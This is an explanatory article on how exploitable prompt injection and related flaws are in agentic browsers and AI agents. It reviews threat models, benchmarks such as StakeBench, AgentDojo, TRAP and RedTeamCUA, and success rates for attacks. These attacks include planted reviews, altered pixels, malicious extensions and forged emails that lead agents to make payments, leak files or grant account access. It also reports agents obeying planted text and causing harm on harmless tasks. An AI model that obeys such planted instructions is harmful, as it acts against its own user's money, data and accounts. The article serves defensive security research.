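# Testing whether security flaws in AI agents and agentic browsers can be exploited in the real world

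## What are agentic browsers, and when is a flaw in one exploitable?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, email or a command line to carry out tasks. An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in or added AI agent that can read pages and, in some products, act on them. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Google's Chrome with Gemini, and Chrome with Anthropic's Claude extension. People ask these browsers to summarise articles, fill in forms, book travel or buy things.

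The agent often works in a browser where its user has already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. It also reads pages that strangers wrote, so a stranger who can put text on one of those pages may be able to steer an agent that has access to the user's accounts. Researchers have known this since early 2023. They find it harder to determine such a flaw's exploitability, meaning how readily a real attacker could use it to cause harm, given the access, effort and luck required.

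### What the agent reads and does

A browsing agent works in a loop. It observes the state of a page, reasons about what to do next, takes an action and receives the new state of the page, repeating these steps until the task is done (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025, *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*). The model only produces output, and the software around it passes in the page, interprets the reply and performs the action. The usual tools let the agent go to an address, extract content from a page, type into a field and submit a form.

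The model receives the page as text, a screenshot, or both. The text comes from the page's markup or from its accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers build for assistive software such as screen readers. To click an element, the model gives the element's identifier if it is working from text, or coordinates if it is working from a screenshot. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that these views exist for other purposes and contain little information about security. In the text version of a shop's page, the model receives a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button as the same kind of element.

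When a user asks an agentic browser to summarise a page of product reviews, the software sends the model the request and the page's content, which may include the reviews, advertisements and, in some products, text that the page hides from human readers. The model writes its summary and the loop ends. The user asked for no action, but in the more capable products the agent still has access to its tools while it reads.

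*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's agent buys a T-shirt over several turns. A planning model reads the shop's page and proposes a step, a separate model checks whether the step serves the user's request, and the browser then carries it out. The agent searches for the shirt, adds it to the cart, then stops at the payment page and asks the user to take over.

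All of this looks to the shop like the customer's own activity. The browser holds a session, the cookies and other state that identify the user to each site. Hossen (2026) notes in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that every request from an agent in that browser carries the user's identity. Some products let users avoid this. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI recommends a logged-out mode for tasks that need no account.

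### Why planted text can redirect an agent

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent serves someone other than its user. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a user asks the agent to summarise unread email. One message, sent by an attacker, asks for tax documents, and the agent forwards them. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not access to the agent, the browser or the account.

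The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection. They argued that an application that fetches outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, so anyone who can write that material can try to direct the model. They also tested this on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, an early relative of today's agentic browsers, and found that hidden text on a web page could influence it.

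Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate channel for commands. A model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and any distinction it draws between instructions and data comes from training.

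Developers try to teach models that distinction by marking each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool, and training the model to give the user's words authority and treat a web page as information only. To test how well this works, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity. They used identical passages under different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. On other text, the classifiers' output depended more on how a passage sounded than on how the developer had labelled it. The degree of this role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

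Warning a model about untrusted text helps, but unevenly. Hossen added an instruction that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. On one version of the test pages, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. On another version, whose wording made each party's role clearer, 1 of 10 did. A developer who tested only the second version would have overestimated how well the instruction worked. Models often separate instructions from data, but nobody can guarantee that they will do so in the next case. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

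### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long had to run untrusted code, and their main protection is the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. A script on one page may read data from another only if all three match (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*).

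If a user has a bank's page open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the browser's same-origin policy stops the malicious page's scripts from reading the balance or pressing a button on the bank's page. This holds even if the malicious page embeds the bank's page in a frame, unless the bank has allowed the access. The user can still copy an account number from one tab to the other by hand, because the policy doesn't restrict what users do.

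An agent, like the user, can read the bank's page, keep what it read in its working history, move to the malicious page and type there. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed between origins. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes carry data between sites this way with no attacker involved, for instance when a user asks for a summary of everything visible and part of it belongs to another site. They used mostly synthetic pages and assumed that the user visits both sites.

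Iqbal names two further protections that weaken in the same way. Websites strip executable code from what visitors post, but an injection is plain prose and passes the filter. Browsers treat certain clicks as proof that a person wanted something, but a click made by an agent doesn't prove that.

This situation has long been known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program holds one party's authority but lets another party choose what to use it on. Hossen retells the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and a caller overwrote that file by naming it as the output destination. Engineers can usually fix the problem by checking that the party making the choice also holds the authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no such check inside them, and concludes that designers should limit what a confused agent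 can do.

### A flaw, a working attack and observed use

Reports about agentic browsers make three different claims, which readers often confuse. The first is that a flaw exists, meaning that something in the product would let planted content do what it should not. The second is that someone has built a working attack. The third is that attackers are using it against people.

A flaw may be only a precondition, something an attack needs but that does no harm alone, such as an agent's access to another site's content. Vendors do not always accept preconditions as reportable problems. OpenAI declined a report from Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, because it lacked an end-to-end attack, one that works from the planted content through to the attacker's final goal. Mudryi and colleagues did include a working exploit when they disclosed a vulnerability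 in the open-source agent Browser Use. Their exploit proves that the attack is possible, but not that any criminal has tried it.

CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* scale, part of a widely used system for scoring software vulnerabilities, makes roughly these distinctions. Its grades are Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked. Attacked includes failed attempts, and it also applies when no attempt is known but someone has made a toolkit that simplifies the attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. According to SecurityWeek, CISA also counts failed attempts, but not scanning, proofs of concept or research. A vulnerability can therefore be classed as exploited even if nobody has lost anything.

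The scale also fits agents imperfectly because the current version, unlike earlier ones, doesn't consider whether an exploit works in most situations or needs hand-tuning by a skilled attacker. This may matter little for ordinary software, but the same injection can succeed against an agent on one run and fail on the next, so its reliability is a large part of what one wants to know.

Specialists can classify the same event differently. Iqbal's list of attacks "already manifesting in practice" includes hidden instructions on Reddit that made agents leak one-time login codes. Hossen describes what appears to be the same case as a disclosure that demonstrated the attack route. By that account, it was a working attack by researchers, not evidence of crime.

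### The conditions for real harm

For planted text to hurt a real user, six things have to happen in order.

1. The user's agent meets the planted content. The attacker must get text onto a page, or into an email or document, that somebody then gives an agent to work on. There is no shortage of places: Iqbal cites a measurement in which third parties appear on 92% of web pages.
2. The agent reads it. The software around the model may leave the content out. Chrome's design withholds embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task, although Iqbal observes that a third party's script can write straight into the main page and escape that check.
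3. The agent obeys it, instead of ignoring it or mentioning it to the user.
4. The agent has the needed access, such as a signed-in account or a view of another site's data.
5. The agent completes the action. It has to find the right form and fill it in correctly, and the service at the other end has to accept the request.
6. No safeguard or person stops it. A safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a confirmation prompt, a blocked site or a detector. It may act at any earlier point, but harm follows only if all of them fail and the user does not step in.

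The chance of harm on a given task is the product of these six chances, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. With invented figures, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding, harm would follow in about 26% of tasks. If one of those chances fell to 1% and the other five stayed the same, the total would drop to about 0.3%. A low total is more reassuring for an individual user than for a vendor, because an attacker can plant one text where thousands of agents will read it, and will choose the place and target to make the least likely conditions more likely to hold.

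Most studies test only some of the six and make assumptions about the rest. Studies of a browser's architecture usually assume that the model will obey the attacker. Iqbal assumes that an attacker can persuade the model of anything, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner likewise ask what follows if an injection succeeds. These studies can show the most damage a persuaded agent could do, but not how often that damage would occur.

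Laboratory attacks start with some of the conditions already met. Hossen's agents, built on Browser Use with two commercial models, had to read a page that contained a planted note, so the first two conditions held by design. The note led the agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account, or to send the account's billing events to an outside address, and the agent completed the unauthorised action in 73 of 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced it, the agent sent no such request in any of 92 runs. This is strong evidence that these agents can obey a planted instruction and complete the unauthorised action. But the test server required no login and never asked for a second confirmation, as a real service might, so the result provides almost no evidence about the sixth condition.

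A second experiment in the same work shows why tests should record whether an agent obeys separately from whether the action completes. Hossen had the service reject any request that didn't match what the user's task had named. The agents again followed the planted note and sent the request in all 70 attack runs, but the service refused every one. Counting obedient agents would therefore give an attack success rate of 100%, even though none of the actions were completed.

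Injections found on live websites, which Iqbal also mentions, are mainly evidence of the first condition, that somebody has planted text where agents may come across it. They do not show whether any agent obeyed that text. Only a confirmed case of a user losing money, data or control of an account establishes all six conditions together, and only for that product as it was that day.

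## What do studies assume about the attacker and the user?

A threat model is a description of what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and what the user does. Researchers use it to state which of those six conditions they assume. Attackers with more access usually succeed more often, but fewer real attackers have that access. An attack that works 97% of the time for someone who already controls part of the victim's browser could be less dangerous than one that works 5% of the time for anyone who can post a comment.

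*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an attacker's success depends partly on where they can write. It tested StakeBench, a set of attacks on shopping agents, against two open-source agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who could write only in the shop's content, such as a product review, succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. An attacker who could write in the user's own request succeeded in 77% to 92%. The attack texts differed between the two conditions, so access may not account for the whole gap.

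### What the attacker controls

An attacker who controls a whole page can change its layout, code and images. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, lists two published attacks of this kind. EIA adds page elements that contain instructions, and WebInject alters the page's pixels. Anyone can set up a website, but an attacker must then get agents to visit it. To control a site that people already use, the attacker must work there or break in.

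StakeBench's attacker has much less control. The tests run on OneStopMarket, a working imitation of an online store. The attacker can change only reviews, ratings and product details, as an ordinary seller or reviewer could, and can't add a pop-up, rearrange the page or touch the agent's software. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this restriction makes their success rates relevant to real shops. A real shop might still remove a planted review before any agent read it.

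Giving the attacker slightly more control can make an attack much more likely to succeed. One test used a planted review to try to make the agent cancel a purchase. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 56% of runs when the review's star rating matched its negative text, and in 19% when the rating contradicted the text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86% of runs either way. Reviewers normally choose both the text and the stars, so GPT-5's sensitivity to a mismatch is weak protection.

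Sellers also choose their product images. In a smaller experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues added false promotional badges to the picture of one of three packs of the same drink. Browser Use with GPT-5 picked that pack in 10% of 30 runs without the badges and in 77% with them. When the shop also displayed a low rating for the pack, the figure fell to 23%.

An attacker who controls only one comment needs the agent to reach it. One induced-purchase attack succeeded against Browser Use in 71% of runs that began at the shop's home page and in 97% of runs that began at the planted text. The gap apparently arose because the agent sometimes searched badly or stopped on the wrong page before reaching the text. More capable agents will make fewer of these early mistakes, so attacks on them could succeed more often than they did here, unless those agents also resist the planted text better.

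Some studies assume the attacker is already inside the browser. In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks that begin with a malicious browser extension the user has installed. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), the extension could take over AI features in five products: Chrome's Gemini Live, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. It needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

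Unlike indirect prompt injection, BragJack does not require the attacker to trick the model. Each assistant takes commands from a web page that its vendor runs, and the extension could tamper with that page to issue commands as the vendor. Training a model to distrust web content would therefore probably do little to stop the attack.

The severity of this depends on what the extension could already do. An extension that can alter web pages is dangerous without any AI, since it can read and change much of what the user sees online. BragJack gave the extension powers that extensions are not supposed to have, such as reading files from the computer. The demonstrations are good evidence that a malicious extension can do more damage in these browsers than in ordinary ones. They don't show how often people install one, and The Hacker News reported no attacks in the wild.

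Other researchers have also assumed that the attacker can get an extension onto the user's computer. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* describes a weakness that let any other extension hijack Claude. The security company Zenity Labs assumed only that the attacker could send an email or a calendar invitation, or post a link on social media. Far more people can send an email than can get an extension onto a stranger's computer. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity used these methods to make five AI browsers act against their users, without the victim clicking anything.

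However, the two kinds of access are not entirely separate. Microsoft found criminals distributing malicious extensions that imitated legitimate AI tools, and observed agentic browsers downloading some of them without the user's explicit approval. An agent can therefore help create the precondition that BragJack assumes.

An attacker may also supply a file that the agent loads, such as an email attachment, a software project or a skill file that gives the agent extra instructions. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* as part of OS-BLIND, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes opened a suspicious attachment, noticed malicious code and declined to run it. When a similar danger was hidden in a professional-looking software project, the same model trusted the project's written instructions and ran its setup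 script without reading it. An attacker who can supply a convincing project therefore has an advantage over one who can send only an attachment.

### What the attacker knows, and how often they can try

Some attacks require the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has access to the parameters and black-box if the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

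*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack, later renamed WebInject, on agents that work from screenshots. The attacker controls a page and changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Using the model's parameters, the attacker can calculate which changes make the model most likely to take a chosen action, such as clicking at a particular spot. The attacker must also guess roughly what users will ask, and which monitors they have, because a monitor's colour settings affect the screenshot.

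On five small open models, WebInject produced the exact action the attacker chose in 96% to 98% of trials. An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters can instead use pop-ups containing written instructions, but the best of these reached 35% on one model and less than 15% on each of the other four. WebInject also did not require the attacker to guess the user's exact words. In one test, rewording the request lowered its success rate only from 99% to 96%.

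Wang, Bloch and colleagues also re-examined earlier attacks whose designers had assumed that the attacker could edit the screenshot itself. Real attackers usually can't, because the agent's software takes the screenshot on the user's own device. When the researchers put the same kind of changes into the web page instead, the success rate was zero on all five models, because turning the page into a screenshot altered the pixels enough to ruin the attack.

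WebInject also makes demanding assumptions. Wang, Bloch and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to alter highly trusted sites such as Amazon, and they did not test whether the altered pages also work against closed models. They gave the model an invented history of earlier steps and counted a trial as a success once the model named the attacker's chosen action, so success did not require any harm to a user. The result is strong evidence that small open models are vulnerable to someone who knows their parameters, but it is of little use for judging the risk in a commercial browser.

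An attacker can know how an agent's software works without having access to the model's parameters. Mudryi and colleagues call their study of Browser Use white-box because they read its public source code. The software put text from web pages at the end of the model's input, where text tends to influence models more, and they argue that this makes injection easier. An attacker could learn the same thing by reading the code.

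Researchers also decide how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback the attacker receives after each one. WebInject's attacker used the model's parameters to adjust each page 2,500 times before any victim visited it. For StakeBench, Wang, Li and colleagues developed their attack texts on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested them on other models without using those models' parameters or feedback to refine the texts.

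Repeated attempts can raise a success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Ding and colleagues ran each OS-BLIND task three times and counted an attack as successful if any run caused harm. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in at least one run on 48% of the tasks, and in all three runs on 89 of the 300 tasks, or about 30%. The chance of harm on a single run must lie between those two figures. Counting harm in any of three runs suits an attacker whose planted text several agents will read, but it overstates the risk to a user who gives the agent the task once.

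### What the user asks for and approves

Safety tests often give an agent an openly harmful request and check whether it refuses, but Ding and colleagues made every request in OS-BLIND harmless. In some tasks the danger is on the screen, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In others it comes from carrying out the request, as when the agent forwards a document that contains passwords. The 300 tasks fall into 12 categories and use eight applications, including Chrome, a word processor and an imitation of Gmail.

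Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73% of tasks in at least one of three runs, compared with 48% for Opus. Most of the open models exceeded 90%. When the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, the models caused harm much less often, because they recognised what the user wanted and refused. A developer who tested only malicious requests would therefore have underestimated how often the agent causes harm when the user is honest.

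When the two Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, which is poorly suited to tasks where the danger appears later. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed in every run, adding an instruction to look for harmful actions and refuse them reduced Opus's failure rate from 100% to 50% and Sonnet's from 98% to 84%.

The user's request can help a model detect that a task is harmful. Some agents use one model to split a job into small steps and another to carry them out. A step such as typing a name into a box looks harmless to a model that hasn't been told what the box is for. Ding and colleagues retested Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone but had carried out as part of such a team. Sonnet caused harm on 28% of the tasks when given the user's original request again, and on 79% when given only the list of small steps.

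The headline OS-BLIND figures cover more than prompt injection. Ding and colleagues count breaches of typical acceptable-use policies as harm, so an agent that writes a strategy guide for a gambling site at the user's request can fail. The 114 phishing and pop-up tasks are closer to the attacks that concern agentic browsers. Opus gave personal information to a fake site in 58% of the phishing tasks and trusted the pop-up in 44% of the rest, again counting a task as failed if any of three runs failed. In the phishing tasks, though, the user's request already leads to the dangerous page, so the benchmark can't show how often agents would reach such a page in ordinary use.

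An attack's success depends on the user's permission as well as the request, and the attacker does best with a goal that the user has already allowed. In one StakeBench attack, the attacker planted a review to make the agent buy a different product. The attack succeeded in 78% of runs when the user had authorised the agent to complete purchases and had described the task as urgent. Without the authorisation it succeeded in 66%, and without the urgency in 61%. It also worked far better when the attacker's product belonged to the category the user wanted. Browser Use then bought the product in 71% of runs and NanoBrowser in 79%, compared with 31% and 28% for a product from another category.

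StakeBench assumes that the user can't step in once the task has begun, as when someone leaves an agent to shop unattended. Chrome's agent doesn't fit this assumption because it stops at the payment page, where the user might notice the wrong item.

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user is the one who answers it. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that an extension could abuse Claude Dispatch to approve prompts itself and run code through the Claude Desktop program. A study that assumes a person answers every prompt would miss this attack. But the attack depends on a malicious extension already being installed, so testing it would reveal little about the risk to most users.

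### Which accounts and tools the agent has

An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can do only what its accounts and tools permit. StakeBench's agents could use stored payment and delivery details, so a planted review could lead to a completed order. Without those details, the agents might only have added items to the shopping basket.

BragJack shows how much an attacker's capabilities vary between products. With the extension running, the attacker could read local files through Chrome and Comet, but not through the other three. Only Chrome gave access to the camera and microphone. The attacker could direct the AI agent in every product except Chrome. The Chrome flaw was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity and the Edge flaw 4.2. Google and Microsoft have fixed both. The other three findings are not in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and are based on Forever Security's own account.

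A threat model should not assume that restrictions on an agent's reach will work. Browser Use's only built-in security mechanism was a list, set by the user, of the sites the agent could visit. Mudryi and colleagues found that a specially written address could get past this list, and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the attacks its researchers carried out on several agentic browsers to inadequate isolation.

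### Who is harmed

Most studies measure whether the attacker achieved a goal at the user's expense. On a shopping site, the victim may instead be a rival seller or the company that runs the site. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore organised StakeBench around 12 kinds of harm to users, sellers and the platform. They wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran each case three times on each of four pairings of agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs. A model labelled the results, and its labels for attack success matched those of human reviewers in 91% of the runs the reviewers checked.

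For attacks planted in shop content, the results by intended victim were as follows.

| Intended victim | Attack succeeded, share of runs | User's task disrupted, share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50% on both agents | 19% on both agents |
| Seller | 60% on NanoBrowser, 57% on Browser Use | 35% on NanoBrowser, 39% on Browser Use |
| Platform | 48% on NanoBrowser, 46% on Browser Use | 35% on both agents |

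Attacks on sellers succeeded most often and disrupted the most shopping tasks. Attacks on users were harder to notice. If half of those attacks succeeded and only 19% disrupted the user's task, then at least 31% succeeded without disrupting it. A user who checked only that the shopping was done would miss these attacks. For example, an agent might buy the right product but also post the user's personal details in a public review.

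The platform figures are less informative. Most come from labelling the same runs a second time, because Wang, Li and colleagues treat nearly any successful attack as also damaging the site's authority or its rules. The division between users and sellers also depends partly on labelling. One attack makes the agent order the same item three times. The researchers count this as harm to the seller, but the user would also pay for two unwanted items.

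The benchmark records how often each kind of harm occurs but doesn't estimate how much damage it would do, so a leaked address and an unfair review each count once. It covers only one imitation shop and two agents, and three runs per case are too few to give reliable figures for individual attacks. Its most useful finding is that one success rate can hide quite different consequences, so a bank, a marketplace and a shopper would each want a different figure.

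### A threat model in layers

Mudryi and colleagues take a broader approach and ask where in an agent's construction an attack can enter and spread. They adapt MAESTRO, an existing framework for analysing the security of AI agents, which has seven layers:

1. the language model and any model that interprets screenshots
2. the data the agent reads or stores, such as page text and cookies
3. the software that builds the model's input and runs its loop
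4. the browser and the computers on which it runs
5. the logs that record what the agent did
6. security controls, such as stored passwords and lists of permitted sites
7. other agents and services with which it exchanges information

One piece of planted text can affect all seven. It enters with the page data and influences the model, whose output leads the agent's software to call a tool. The browser carries out the action, which may expose a password or cookie. The logs may then be false or confusing, and the agent may pass bad information to other agents. A study that examines only the model would miss most of this sequence.

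To help compare threat models, the researchers also separate initial access, or how the attacker first gains influence over the agent, from what the attacker does afterwards. WebInject concerns initial access, while BragJack assumes the attacker already has a foothold and examines what the attacker can do with it. Mudryi and colleagues connected the two stages in Browser Use by showing that planted text could make the agent reveal stored login details, a flaw they rated 8.8 out of 10.

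Mudryi and colleagues' threat model is best used as a checklist of what can go wrong. They don't estimate how likely any of the threats is, and the severity ratings describe how bad a flaw would be if exploited. They expect closed products to share some of Browser Use's weaknesses because they have similar designs. That is plausible, but they tested only Browser Use.

### How common the assumptions are

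Applying a study's success rate to real users requires knowing how often its assumptions hold, and researchers have measured very little of this. In the table, "no data" means that none of the studies discussed above measured how often the assumption holds.

| Assumption | How common in practice | Data on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can post a review or send an email | Very common, since ordinary users can do both | No data on how often agents read hostile ones |
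| The attacker controls a whole page | Easy on a new site, hard on an established one | No data on how often agents visit such pages |
| A malicious extension is already installed | It happens: Microsoft found look-alike AI extensions in real use | No data on the share of agentic-browser users affected |
| The agent opens or runs a stranger's file | Plausible in email and programming work | No data |
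| The attacker knows the model's parameters | Possible for open models, unlikely for the leading closed ones | No data on how many people use agents built on open models |
| The attacker can practise beforehand | Likely, since anyone can use the public products | No data on how many attempts real attackers make |
| The user's request is harmless | Probably the usual case | No data |
| The user authorises purchases and does not watch | Depends on the product and the person | No data |
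| The agent is signed in to valuable accounts | Likely when it works in the user's everyday browser | No data on how often users choose a logged-out mode |

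## How do researchers build realistic tests without harming anyone?

Testing these attacks on real services could hurt people. If a researcher posted a malicious review on a real shopping site, strangers' agents might read it and follow its instructions. Most researchers therefore attack agents inside imitations of real services, where the money, messages and users are fake. A close imitation is a better guide to real attacks than a crude one, but it takes more work to build, and its complexity can make it hard to tell why an attack worked or failed.

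### One test case from start to finish

In a typical test case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an office worker asks an agent to read recent email and answer a customer's request, looking up whatever it needs in the company's systems. The agent can use simulated versions of Gmail, PayPal and the customer database Salesforce. Before the agent starts, a script fills these services with emails and records invented to fit a fictional user.

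The attacker wants a $2,500 PayPal payment and emails the worker from an ordinary outside address. The email contains a forged conversation in which the worker seems to have agreed to pay.

The harness, the software that runs the test, gives the agent the worker's request and records what it does. The agent may overlook the email, reject it, ask the worker about it or pay. Once the agent stops, a program checks the simulated services, and the attack counts as a success only if the payment went through. The harness then restores every service to its starting state so that the next agent gets the same inbox.

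DTap has 150 customer-database cases in which the user is honest and a third party attacks. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro achieved the attacker's goal in 69.9% of them, one running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40.6%, and one running GPT-5.5 in 32.4%.

A program can check whether an attack worked by looking for its result, such as a payment, without reading the planted text as instructions. Having a language model judge the record of each run would save writing a separate check for every case, but *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that planted text good enough to fool the agent might fool the grading model too.

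Researchers also need comparison runs to interpret an attack's success rate. They run the ordinary tasks without an attack to see whether the agent can do them. Chen and colleagues also gave agents the harmful goals openly, and the agents refused nearly all of them, so the successes in the main test depended on how the attacker presented the goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes another check, included in AgentDojo, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as if it were the user's request. If the agent can't carry out the goal even then, its failure to do so under attack doesn't show that it resisted.

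### Simulated tools

AgentDojo, from 2024, is the simplest of the main test environments. The agent calls functions that return calendar entries, send messages or move money, rather than clicking through websites. These functions read and change a store of made-up data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They then paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases.

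The planted text fills marked slots in places where outsiders could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page. The designers recorded which data each task requires so they could put the text where the agent would read it. By design, then, the agent encounters the planted content and reads it, which meets the first two of the six conditions for real harm.

The researchers tested ten models. Against GPT-4o, then one of the two most capable, their main attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the user and the model by the right names, and in about 23% when it got either name wrong. In the Slack setting, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker had written much of what the tools returned. The attack never achieved one travel goal, which required two unrelated actions, because GPT-4o often completed only one of them.

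Those models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark because it is cheap to run and easy to repeat. It has grown to more than 900 pairs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found mistakes in the benchmark. In some cases the planted text replaced information that the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed it. One check failed any agent that sent the right message and then an extra one. After they repaired such cases, GPT-4o completed the user's task under attack 72% of the time, up from 61%.

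A mistake in another simulated benchmark, Agent Security Bench, had a much larger effect. Its test harness added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools from the same full set, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%, so the harness had caused most of the apparent vulnerability.

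### Cloned websites

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests browsing agents on copies of six well-known sites: Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. It combines 18 ordinary tasks, three for each site, with 35 attack templates, making 630 cases. The planted text replaces something a user could edit, such as an event's location or part of a profile, and is written to persuade the agent to click a button or link.

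TRAP counts one click as a successful attack. Korgul and colleagues argue that once the agent is on a page the attacker controls, the attacker chooses everything it reads next. That makes the click a serious failure, but the agent might still refuse to hand over a password on the next page. TRAP's figures therefore show how often agents took a first step towards harm, while DTap's show how often they completed it.

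Averaged over six models, the attacks succeeded in 25% of runs. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 43%. Both models were released in 2025. Attacks succeeded less often against LLaMA 4 Maverick (17%) than against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (20%), but this may be more because LLaMA is less capable than because it is more cautious. Without an attack, LLaMA completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, while Claude completed 83%.

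Researchers control the copies, so they can change one feature and leave the rest alone. When the user hadn't told the agent where to look on the LinkedIn copy, attacks on three open models succeeded 52% of the time with text planted in a person's "About" section and 4% of the time with text planted in a random post. In a matched test on the Gmail copy, a planted button worked in 46% to 66% of attempts, depending on the model, and a planted link worked in 6% to 9%.

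The button attacks also make TRAP less realistic. Buttons accounted for 77.5% of its successful attacks, but if one user put a working button in a post or calendar entry, many real sites would remove it or show it to other users as plain text. TRAP can also give the agent an extra reason to obey the planted text. In one calendar case, the user asks where an event will take place, and the planted text has replaced the event's location. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar fault in AgentDojo.

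### Combined web and desktop environments

Some agents operate a whole computer, so text on a web page can lead them to delete or leak the user's files. Benchmarks limited to the web, such as WASP, can't test this. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, with working imitations of Reddit, Slack and Google Drive. The agent helps a user with a technical job, such as installing unfamiliar software by following advice found online.

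There are nine such jobs and 24 attacker goals. Each job and each goal is worded in two ways, which gives 864 tests. A script writes the planted text directly into the website's database, but only in places where ordinary users can write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. The attacker has to guess the user's request without seeing it. The tests cover cases in which the guess is right, so they represent an attacker who has planted the text on a well-chosen page.

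In early trials, GPT-4o often never reached the page with the planted text. Counting those runs as resisted attacks would treat a failure to navigate as caution, so Liao and colleagues start most of their tests with the agent already on that page.

From there, GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal in 66.2% of tests, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.9%, and OpenAI's Operator in 7.6%. The researchers ran each test three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any run succeeded. For Operator, they assumed an attentive user and treated the attack as blocked whenever Operator asked for permission during the harmful part or warned of an injection. With a user who approves everything, Operator's figure was 30.9%.

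An agent can also try to follow an attacker's instructions but fail to carry them out. To detect these attempts, Liao and colleagues had a language model read each run and judge whether the agent had tried. GPT-4o tried in 92.5% of tests. On the forum, it tried to leak the user's files in 88% of the relevant tests but never succeeded.

They then chose 50 of the tests in which attacks had succeeded most often and ran them from the beginning. The outcomes for three Claude models, the first two from 2025 and the last from 2026, are below. Opus 4.5 has results for only 46 tests.

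| What happened | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 25 | 38 | 25 |
| Agent never reached the planted text | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent ignored the text | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent obeyed but failed to finish | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent recognised the attack | 0 | 3 | 25 |

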